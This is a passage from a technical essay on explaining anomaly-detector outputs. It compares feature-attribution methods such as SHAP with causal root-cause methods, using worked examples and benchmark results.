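In the first system, lowering $Y$ clears the alarm but leaves $X$ at its abnormal value of 3. Suppose $X$ is the speed of a pump and $Y$ is the pressure downstream of it. An operator can stop the alarm by opening a relief valve to lower the pressure, but the pump will still be running too fast. This may be worse than doing nothing, because the alarm was the only sign of the fault.

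All four actions clear this alarm, but that isn't guaranteed. At $(1.5,-1.5)$, which scores 11.25, lowering $X$ to 1.26 with $Y$ fixed brings the score to 9.21. If $X$ causes $Y$, however, $Y$ also falls, to $-1.74$, so the actual score is 10.59 and the alarm continues. The noise of $-3$ in $Y$ contributes 9 points by itself, so $X$ would have to fall below 0.46 to stop the alarm.

Janzing and colleagues object to likelihood compensation for the same reason, because its corrections change a prediction model's inputs rather than anything in the world.

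### Hidden common causes and symptoms

There is also a third system with the same distribution, in which neither variable causes the other. Let an unmeasured variable $Z$ have variance ⅔, and let

$$X=Z+E_1,\qquad Y=1.5\,Z+E_2,$$

where $E_1$ has variance ⅓ and $E_2$ has variance ½. The most probable account of $(3,4)$ is that $Z$ was about 2.33. In squared and standardised form, that contributes 8.17 to the score, with 1.33 from the noise of $X$ and 0.5 from the noise of $Y$. The total is again 10. The root cause is now most likely $Z$, but an attribution still has to divide the score between $X$ and $Y$, because they are the only features. Both counterfactuals would work as predicted in this system, and neither would change $Z$.

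Common causes like this are normal in practice. Janzing and colleagues studied daily flows at four measuring stations on English rivers. On 13 March 2019, the flow was highly unusual at all four, even at the downstream station after they accounted for water arriving from upstream. They suggest heavy rain early that morning as the explanation, but rainfall was not in the data, so an attribution could only have assigned the anomaly to stations.

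A missing variable can even shift the attribution from the cause to its effect. For example, suppose a water tank has an inflow with variance 3 and an outflow that normally follows the inflow, with noise of variance 1. The change in the water level is the inflow minus the outflow, plus a tiny gauge error. One day a faulty valve raises the outflow by 6 while the inflow is average, so the level falls by 6.

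If the detector receives all three measurements, the exact Mahalanobis decomposition attributes the entire score of 36 to the outflow, which is correct. If the inflow is missing, the score is still about 36, but the decomposition, though still arithmetically exact, attributes nearly all of it to the level. Given only the level and the outflow, an outflow of 6 is expected when the level falls by 6, so the outflow receives almost none of the score. An engineer following this result would inspect the tank instead of the valve.

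The level is only a symptom here, and detectors often have many such inputs. Li and colleagues developed their method for patients with a rare disease caused by a mutation in a single gene. The mutation changes that gene's activity, which changes the activity of other genes, so one mutation can produce many abnormal values in a patient's data. The downstream abnormalities may be real and important for treatment, but correcting them individually would leave the mutation in place.

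### Is it enough that the explanation is causal about the model?

Defenders of these methods can correctly reply that the explanations describe causes of the detector's behavior. Someone auditing or debugging the detector needs to know how an input affects the score. The blurring experiment with product photographs worked because the question was what the detector responded to.

The harder question is when such an effect also shows something about the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study models that predict an outcome from a set of features. They measure how much the prediction changes, on average, when someone changes one feature and keeps the others fixed. They proved that this average is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome, if three conditions hold:

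- the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities, and the dependencies in the data match the causal graph
- no variables are missing
- none of the features is an effect of the outcome, directly or indirectly

The last condition is easy to break. In the running example, the best prediction of $Y$ from $X$ is $x$, whichever variable causes the other, so raising $X$ by 1 always raises the prediction by 1. If $X$ causes $Y$, the real $Y$ rises too, but if $Y$ causes $X$, the real $Y$ doesn't change.

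Cheng and colleagues illustrate the problem of missing variables with the familiar example of ice cream sales and drownings. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will predict more drownings if the sales figure is raised, even though ice cream does not cause them. Their theorem allows features that stand in for an unmeasured cause, so ice cream sales would count as an acceptable stand-in for hot weather. That may be reasonable for judging whether a model has learned something sensible, but it does not help in deciding what to change.

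The theorem is even less useful for an ordinary anomaly score. The outcome is then the score itself, which the detector calculates from the features, so all three conditions can hold trivially. They establish only that the features cause the score, not which feature disturbed which.

### Can the explanation at least narrow the search?

A technician with a thousand sensors may be content with a list of ten possible root causes. There is a good case for this in linear systems, where the list sometimes narrows to one. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) shows how to obtain a short list without knowing the causal graph, provided the disturbance is strong and spreads through the system according to the usual equations. The list contains the true root causes, plus any of their direct causes that are in a feedback loop with them.

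The 2025 preprint of *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* describes a calculation that multiplies the observed deviations by the inverse covariance matrix, giving $\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$. Without feedback loops, the unique root cause is the only variable that has a large value in this product and is itself abnormal. Multiplying each value by the feature's own deviation gives the exact Mahalanobis contributions, so a contribution is large only if both factors are.

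Suppose that $X$ causes $Y$, a severe fault puts $X$ at 30, and ordinary noise adds 1 to $Y$, giving the point $(30,31)$. The exact contributions are 870 for $X$ and 31 for $Y$, which clearly identifies $X$. The minimum value function gives 660 and 241 because it still averages the correct order with the wrong one.

This is consistent with the argument from the two systems because it relies on an additional assumption, that there was only one fault. If $Y$ caused $X$, the point $(30,31)$ would require $Y$ to be 22 standard deviations from its mean and $X$ to be another 20.5 from the value that $Y$ predicts, so two extreme faults would have had to occur at once. The assumption rules this out. Li and colleagues proved the general result for linear systems without hidden common causes. If exactly one variable has shifted, and one ignores ordinary noise, then at least one order of the variables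 leaves a single non-zero entry in $\xi$. Whenever that happens, the entry belongs to the root cause. One can therefore identify the root cause even when the data don't determine the causal order.

The assumption doesn't help much at $(3,4)$. The entries are 3 and 1 in one order and 2.8 and 1.4 in the other, so a single fault plus ordinary noise is plausible in either order. A hidden common cause can also look like a fault in $X$, even at $(30,31)$. The result concerns linear systems and their covariance matrix, and nothing comparable follows for SHAP values from an isolation forest or an autoencoder. Those values may still be a useful list of places to look.

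A short list of features is safe to rely on only if it includes the root cause. In the example of the tank without the inflow measurement, a technician who looked only at features with a substantial contribution would have wrongly ruled out the outflow.

### Isn't the most abnormal feature usually the cause?

Sometimes it is, and there are theorems about when. Suppose that the root cause $r$ shifts by a large amount and that each unit of the shift moves a downstream variable $k$ by $\alpha$. Li and colleagues proved that $r$ will then have the larger squared z-score if

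$$\mathrm{Var}(X_k)>\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_r),$$

and the smaller one if the inequality is reversed. The condition always holds if no two variables are connected by more than one route in the causal graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows. It also holds if every direct effect in the system is positive or zero.

It can fail when another variable influences both $r$ and $k$ and the influences partly cancel. In the tank, for example, the outflow varies a lot but the level hardly does, because inflow and outflow normally balance. The faulty valve therefore moves the outflow by 3 of its standard deviations and the level by almost 6 of its own.

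Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with five simulated variables, shifting one of them, the root cause, by 10. Four of the five then look abnormal. Based on their equations, the shift is 3.0 standard deviations in the root cause but 3.4 and 3.2 in two downstream variables, so a ranking by z-score would tend to put the root cause third. The exact Mahalanobis decomposition would attribute the whole effect of the shift to the root cause, as long as the detector had all five variables.

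Another defence starts from the idea that small anomalies rarely cause large ones. Janzing and colleagues express each anomaly as $S=-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability of a value at least as extreme. They proved that

$$P\{S(Y)\ge c+\delta\mid S(X)\ge c\}\le e^{-\delta}.$$

If $X$ scores at least 5, for instance, the probability that $Y$ scores 8 or more is at most 5%. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, use this to argue that the variables with the highest scores are reasonable candidates for the root cause. The final version of the paper, by Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025), restricts the guarantee to a single root cause in a graph with at most one route between any two variables. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) extends the principle that weak outliers cannot cause strong ones,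 using a more general measure of how unusual something is.

The tank is consistent with this principle, since the outflow was a strong anomaly given the inflow. It looked weak only because its z-score ignored the inflow. Any ranking that scores each variable separately likewise ignores relationships between variables. *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026) notes that score-based methods without a causal graph commonly assume that the root cause has the highest score.

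The inequality also holds with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged, so it can't determine the direction of causation. At $(3,4)$, the scores are 5.9 for $X$ and 5.4 for $Y$, and either anomaly could easily have caused the other.

### What if time or an expert supplies the direction?

The argument from equal distributions no longer applies if the analyst knows the order of events and the detector and the data don't contain it. If $X$ became abnormal an hour before $Y$, an arrow from $Y$ to $X$ is hard to defend. But a slow sensor or a log that records only hourly averages can reverse the recorded order. A common cause can also reach one variable first, as when rain arrives at one river station before another, and the earlier anomaly looks like the cause of the later one.

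Expert knowledge often settles the causal direction more reliably, but it has to be knowledge of what affects what. Janzing and colleagues describe a shopping website whose web service calls a database, so a diagram of the software has an arrow from the web service to the database. Delays travel the other way, because a slow database keeps the web service waiting, and an engineer has to reverse the arrows to get the causal graph. In a river, influence can run both ways, because high water downstream can slow the flow from upstream.

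In the running example, an engineer who knows that $X$ drives $Y$, and that nothing else drives both, can drop the second row of the table and use 9 and 1 instead of 5.5 and 4.5.

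## What would a causal explanation of an anomaly need?

An engineer who knows that $X$ drives $Y$ can compare $Y$ with the value $X$ should have produced. Janzing and colleagues generalized this comparison into a method in 2019 and extended it in 2022. The full method needs three things that LIME and SHAP do not: a causal graph, an equation for each variable, and a way to recover each variable's noise from the observed values.

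### Was a value unexpected given its causes?

The method first scores all variables on one scale using $-\log P$, described earlier, where $P$ is the probability of a value at least as extreme as the observed one. Any existing anomaly score, such as the absolute z-score, can define what counts as extreme. A score of 5 means 0.7% of normal values are at least as extreme. The conditional score uses the same formula, but computes $P$ from the variable's distribution given the observed values of its direct causes. In the running example, the conditional score of $Y$ depends only on the noise, $y-x$.

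| Point | $X$ | $Y$ on its own | $Y$ given $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2,\,3)$ | 3.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| $(3,\,4)$ | 5.9 | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| $(1.5,\,-1.5)$ | 2.0 | 1.2 | 5.9 |

The first row is Janzing and colleagues' example, described earlier. $Y$ is a stronger outlier than $X$ when each is scored alone, but its conditional score is low because its noise was ordinary. In the third row, neither value is unusual alone, but $Y$ is very unusual given $X$. In normal data, the conditional score of $Y$ is independent of $X$, so it doesn't rise only because $X$ is extreme.

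Janzing and colleagues tested this on 190 random causal graphs with 18 variables each. Most of the equations were nonlinear. Each variable had a 15% chance of being a root cause, in which case they shifted its noise by a set number of standard deviations. They flagged variables whose score exceeded a threshold. Conditional scores had a higher average AUC than ordinary z-scores at every size of shift. The test favors the conditional score because that score estimates the noise they shifted, and because they gave the method the correct graph.

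On 16 March 2019, the flow at the downstream station in the English river data was 9.58 standard deviations from its mean. It was only 2.39 standard deviations from the flow predicted from the three upstream stations, so most of the anomaly had come from upstream.

### Dividing one variable's score among the causes

Conditional scores show which variables misbehaved, but not how much each one contributed to a particular problem, such as a slow website. For that, the 2022 version attributes the outlier score of one target variable to the noises of that variable and everything upstream of it:

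1. Draw the causal graph and fit each variable's equation to normal data.
2. For the anomalous case, calculate each noise as the difference between the observed value and the value its equation predicts. (This assumes that noise is simply added.)
3. Keep some noises as observed, replace the others with random normal ones, and calculate the probability that the target is at least as extreme as it was.
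4. Repeat this for every set of noises, and use Shapley's formula to average how much each noise changes the log of that probability.

The contributions add up to the target's outlier score. For the alarm at $(3,4)$, with $Y$ as the target, the probabilities are:

| Noises kept as observed | Chance of a $Y$ at least this extreme |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.47% |
| Only that of $X$ | 15.9% |
| Only that of $Y$ | 0.14% |
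| Both | 100% |

The noise of $X$ contributes 3.5 if it comes first and 6.6 if it comes second, for an average of 5.1. The noise of $Y$ contributes $-1.2$ or 1.8, for an average of 0.3. So the noise of $X$ accounts for about 94% of the score of 5.4. If $Y$ caused $X$ instead, nothing would be upstream of $Y$, and the noise of $Y$ would account for the entire score.

At $(1.5,-1.5)$, the score for $Y$ alone is only 1.2, so this calculation has almost nothing to explain. An analyst whose detector flags unusual combinations should also look at the conditional scores.

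The method attributes most of an anomaly's score to rare conditions. Suppose an outage happens only when a cable breaks, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a certain machine is running, which is true half the time. The broken cable contributes 6.9 to the outage's score and the machine contributes 0.7. This matches how people usually talk about causes. As Janzing and colleagues put it, something that happens every week can't explain a sudden crash in the Dow Jones index.

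Less intuitively, the strength of a link may not matter. Suppose $Y=10X+N$ and both noises are 3, so $X$ contributes 30 of $Y$'s 33. If only high values count as extreme, the two noises get equal credit, because replacing either one with a normal value leaves the same small chance of reaching 33. This holds even though replacing $X$ would usually make $Y$ fall much further. An algebra slip in the appendix of the 2022 paper leads to a slightly different result, but the conclusion there that the factor of 10 is irrelevant is correct. Counting a slightly smaller $Y$ as the same event would give $X$ more credit, and the oddity fades when many variables influence the target.

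### How well does the method rank root causes?

For the 2022 version, the researchers generated 1,000 random graphs with linear equations and at least ten variables upstream of the target. They fitted each graph's equations to 2,000 normal rows, then created ten outliers per graph by setting one to five noise terms to between 3 and 5 standard deviations. The Shapley method ranked the root causes better than z-scores did, whether the researchers graded only the top-ranked variable or the top ten.

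They also deleted 10%, 20% or 40% of the arrows before fitting the equations. The rankings got worse, but on average they were never worse than those from z-scores. The researchers warn against generalising from this, since badly wrong equations could make the rankings worse still. The reference ranking ordered root causes by the strength of their influence on the target, so a correct calculation could sometimes score lower because of the oddity just described.

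### What if the graph or equations are incomplete?

Okati and colleagues point out that most of the orders in Shapley's formula require the equations themselves, which even experiments can't always reveal. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are switches, and $Y$ is on half the time whether $X$ is on or off. $X$ may have no effect on $Y$, or a hidden coin toss may decide each time whether $Y$ matches $X$ or takes the opposite state. No experiment on the two switches can distinguish these systems, but they differ in whether $Y$ would have changed on a particular occasion if $X$ had been different.

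The problem disappears if every cause comes before its effects in the order, because the probabilities then depend only on the graph and the data. In that order, the contributions at $(3,4)$ are 3.5 for $X$ and 1.8 for $Y$. This is enough if the aim is to find a single root cause rather than to measure every contribution. Okati and colleagues also propose a search through the graph that uses only each variable's own anomaly score. It needs no cut-off for "anomalous", unlike older searches, which look for an anomalous variable whose direct causes are all normal.

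An anomaly can come from a faulty link as well as a faulty variable. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) gives each arrow a strength that can vary, which suits a computer network where the connection between two healthy servers may fail. The point $(1.5,-1.5)$ could come from noise of $-3$ in $Y$, or from a link that now reverses the sign of $X$. We can't tell which from one point, but we can from a batch of abnormal points, because a reversed link would make $Y$ fall as $X$ rises. The paper's method, BIGEN, re-estimates the link strengths from such a batch, then attributes the target's score to links and variables using integrated gradients, which scale to far larger graphs than exact Shapley values.

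If nobody knows the causal graph, software can try to learn it from data. Yokoyama, Shingaki and colleagues (2024), in *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis…*, used this approach to explain large errors of a black-box prediction model. In their first test, $X_1$ and $X_3$ influenced $X_2$, which influenced the outcome. They added a very large disturbance to $X_1$ and repeated the test 50 times. Their method identified $X_1$, while LIME, integrated gradients, likelihood compensation, its probabilistic version and z-scores almost never did. Most of these identified $X_2$, which had only passed the disturbance on. The test clearly shows that a useful predictor can differ from a root cause, though it covers only one small system.

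A second test added one to three false arrows to the correct graph. Accuracy was 66% for weak disturbances, 85% for medium ones and 99% for the strongest, regardless of how many arrows were added. This is only limited evidence that the method tolerates errors in the graph. The added arrows created no loops, and with enough data the fitted strength of such an arrow is close to zero. The test didn't include missing or reversed arrows.

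The method's advantage was small on real data. Yokoyama and colleagues used it to explain the five largest errors in forecasts of the water flowing into a dam in Hokkaido. The top two variables were soil-water estimates for two places upstream, which makes sense geographically, but a plain z-score gave the same two.

### A comparison of six methods

*Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* extends BIGEN's approach to nonlinear equations and to noise whose size depends on a variable's causes. Its method, SIREN, trains networks to estimate the slope of each noise term's log-density, then adds up these slopes along random paths from the outlier back to normal data. After training, SIREN no longer needs the training data.

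The paper compares SIREN with five other methods on simulated systems, and methods that need a graph get the correct one. The table shows NDCG, which is 100 if the root causes are ranked first and in the right order. For the supply chain, NDCG depends only on the top-ranked variable. CIRCA ranks variables by how far they are from the values predicted from their direct causes, much like the conditional score.

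| Method | Random graphs | Cloud services | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 85.0 | 92.1 | 92.7 |
| BIGEN | 75.7 | 89.4 | 56.8 |
| CIRCA | 73.1 | 72.3 | 71.0 |
| Shapley values of the noises | 58.6 | 92.2 | 77.0 |
| Search for anomalies with normal causes | 51.4 | 50.4 | 62.8 |
| z-score | 41.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |

The 2022 Shapley method matched SIREN on the cloud services, where delays add up, so SIREN is probably worth its extra complexity only for nonlinear systems. CIRCA clearly beat the Shapley method on the random graphs but clearly lost to it on the cloud services, so neither is a safe default. When the paper graded the top four variables in the supply chain instead of one, the z-score method scored 69.8, close to the Shapley method's 71.6 but well below SIREN's 82.0.

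### Is the process broken, or the sensor?

The methods described so far assume that every recorded value is true. Suhr and colleagues distinguish each variable's true value from its reading. A change in the process alters the true value and the variables downstream, while a measurement error alters only the reading.

Suppose the sensors in the running example report $(4,0)$. If $X$ really is 4, then $X$ is far from normal, and $Y$ also needs noise of $-4$ to equal 0. If the sensor for $X$ is wrong, that one failure explains both readings. Suhr and colleagues' method, CALI, favors explanations with few failures. Each variable can have a changed process, a wrong reading, both or neither, which gives about a billion combinations for 15 variables. CALI therefore starts with no failures and adds one at a time, as long as each addition makes the data sufficiently more probable.

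When a variable has nothing downstream, like $Y$ in the running example, no amount of data can distinguish a broken sensor from a real fault.

Suhr and colleagues compared CALI with other causal methods and with SHAP values from an autoencoder. They measured what share of the true root causes appeared at the top of each method's ranking. On simulated data with 15 variables, CALI was best with the correct graph and a close second with a graph learned from data. On measurements from a laboratory device built for testing causal methods, CALI found 90% of the root causes when it had the correct graph and the disturbances were of medium strength.

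When the disturbances were strong, however, SHAP did as well as CALI with the correct graph and better than CALI with a learned graph. Suhr and colleagues suggest that the device's causal graph is unusually shallow. No chain of causes in it has more than two arrows, so a disturbance can't travel far. This is the best available direct comparison with SHAP, and it suggests SHAP can find root causes when faults are large and causal chains are short. Every method did badly on data about proteins in cells, where the disturbances were weak.

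CALI's results for New York taxi trips show why the distinction is useful. One trip was recorded as covering 9.4 miles in 12 seconds and costing \$2.50. CALI attributed this to a wrong distance reading, which is consistent with the nearly identical pick-up and drop-off points. For a 1.8-mile trip that cost \$52, it reported a change in how the fare was set. This was also right, but nothing had gone wrong, because \$52 was the flat fare for trips involving JFK airport. A root cause in this sense is a departure from the usual process, and someone still has to decide whether it is a fault.

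### Adding a causal graph to Shapley values

A more modest option is to keep explaining the detector's score, but to use a causal graph in the calculation. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the value function as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)],$$

where $do$ means an intervention on the real features, so everything downstream of them adjusts. In marginal SHAP, by contrast, the intervention changes only the model's inputs.

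Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Two days are both 13 °C, one in autumn and one in winter. The marginal values are the same for both days. The causal values differ because they also include the season's effect on the prediction through temperature, and 13 °C is warm for winter but cool for autumn.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues credit to Frye and colleagues, average only over feature orders in which causes in the graph come before their effects, and typically use conditional expectations. They therefore give the season full credit for its effect through temperature, whereas causal Shapley values split that credit between season and temperature.

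The two approaches can give opposite answers for an anomaly score. Here are the values for $X$ and $Y$ at $(3,4)$, calculated for the squared Mahalanobis distance:

| Shapley values | If $X$ causes $Y$ | If $Y$ causes $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 5, 3 | 5, 3 |
| Causal | 0, 8 | 9.5, −1.5 |
| Asymmetric | 8, 0 | 1, 7 |

Causal Shapley values give more credit to the effect in both cases. If $X$ causes $Y$, forcing $Y$ to 4 leaves $X$ near 0. That combination is very unusual and scores 18 on average. Setting $X$ to 3 afterwards makes the combination less unusual and lowers the score to 10, so $X$ gets $-8$ when $Y$ is set first, which cancels the $+8$ it gets when $X$ is set first. These values correctly describe how interventions would change the score, but they are a poor guide to the root cause.

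Asymmetric Shapley values work much better here. For this detector, each value is the variable's squared noise divided by the noise variance, minus 1, which is the average of that ratio in normal data. The values can still be misleading when a hidden common cause links two features, because using conditional expectations then attributes an effect to a feature that doesn't have it.

Heskes and colleagues also object that a causal arrow with zero strength can change asymmetric Shapley values. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is true. When the output is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each feature ¼. Declaring that the first feature precedes the second changes these values to 0 and ½, although the data and the model are the same. This is a real drawback for explaining predictions in general, but for anomaly scores it seems a smaller problem than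 ranking effects above their causes.

### What happens when the assumptions fail?

Some mistakes in the graph are more serious than others. An unnecessary arrow does little harm if there is enough data to estimate its strength. If an arrow is missing, the conditional score does not account for that cause, and if all the arrows are missing, it is the ordinary score for each variable. A reversed arrow is worse because it can lead to attributing the anomaly to the effect instead of the cause, as it does for the alarm at $(3,4)$. Learned graphs can contain all three mistakes. On the laboratory device, Suhr and colleagues found that the learned graphs differed substantially from the correct one even when the data contained no anomalies.

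Most of these methods also require a graph without feedback loops. The short-list method described earlier, from *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, allows loops but requires linear equations.

Hidden variables cause two problems. If the root cause isn't in the data, no method can identify it, and Janzing and colleagues assume that the data include it. A hidden common cause can also make the estimated equations wrong. If it produced the whole correlation between $X$ and $Y$, a regression would still estimate that $Y$ rises by 1 with each unit of $X$, even though changing $X$ wouldn't change $Y$. Weather is a hidden common cause of the river flows, so in 2022 the researchers assumed that the downstream station's flow was the sum of the three upstream flows plus any water that entered in between, instead of estimating the equation from data. Such physical knowledge is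 probably the best protection, but few systems have an equation that simple.

Some noise can't be recovered even with the correct equation. If a sensor records only whether the pressure exceeded a limit, many noise values fit the same reading, so the second step of the method has no single answer.

The hardest problem may be that researchers fit the equations to normal data and then apply them to anomalies. Suppose a pipe in the running example can't carry more than 5, so $Y$ stops rising there. Normal data hardly ever reach this limit, so a straight line fits them well. If a fault raises $X$ to 10, the equation predicts 10 for $Y$, but the sensor reads 5. The conditional score then places $Y$ five standard deviations from its predicted value, although the pipe behaved as it always does. A more flexible model wouldn't necessarily help, because it would have almost no data in that region either.

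Tail probabilities have the same weakness. Okati and colleagues note that a score estimated by counting rows can't exceed the logarithm of the row count. With 2,000 normal rows the limit is 7.6, which a Gaussian variable reaches at about 3.5 standard deviations. Beyond that, a severe fault and a catastrophic one get the same score. Assuming a Gaussian distribution removes the limit, but the scores then depend on the shape of a tail nobody has observed.
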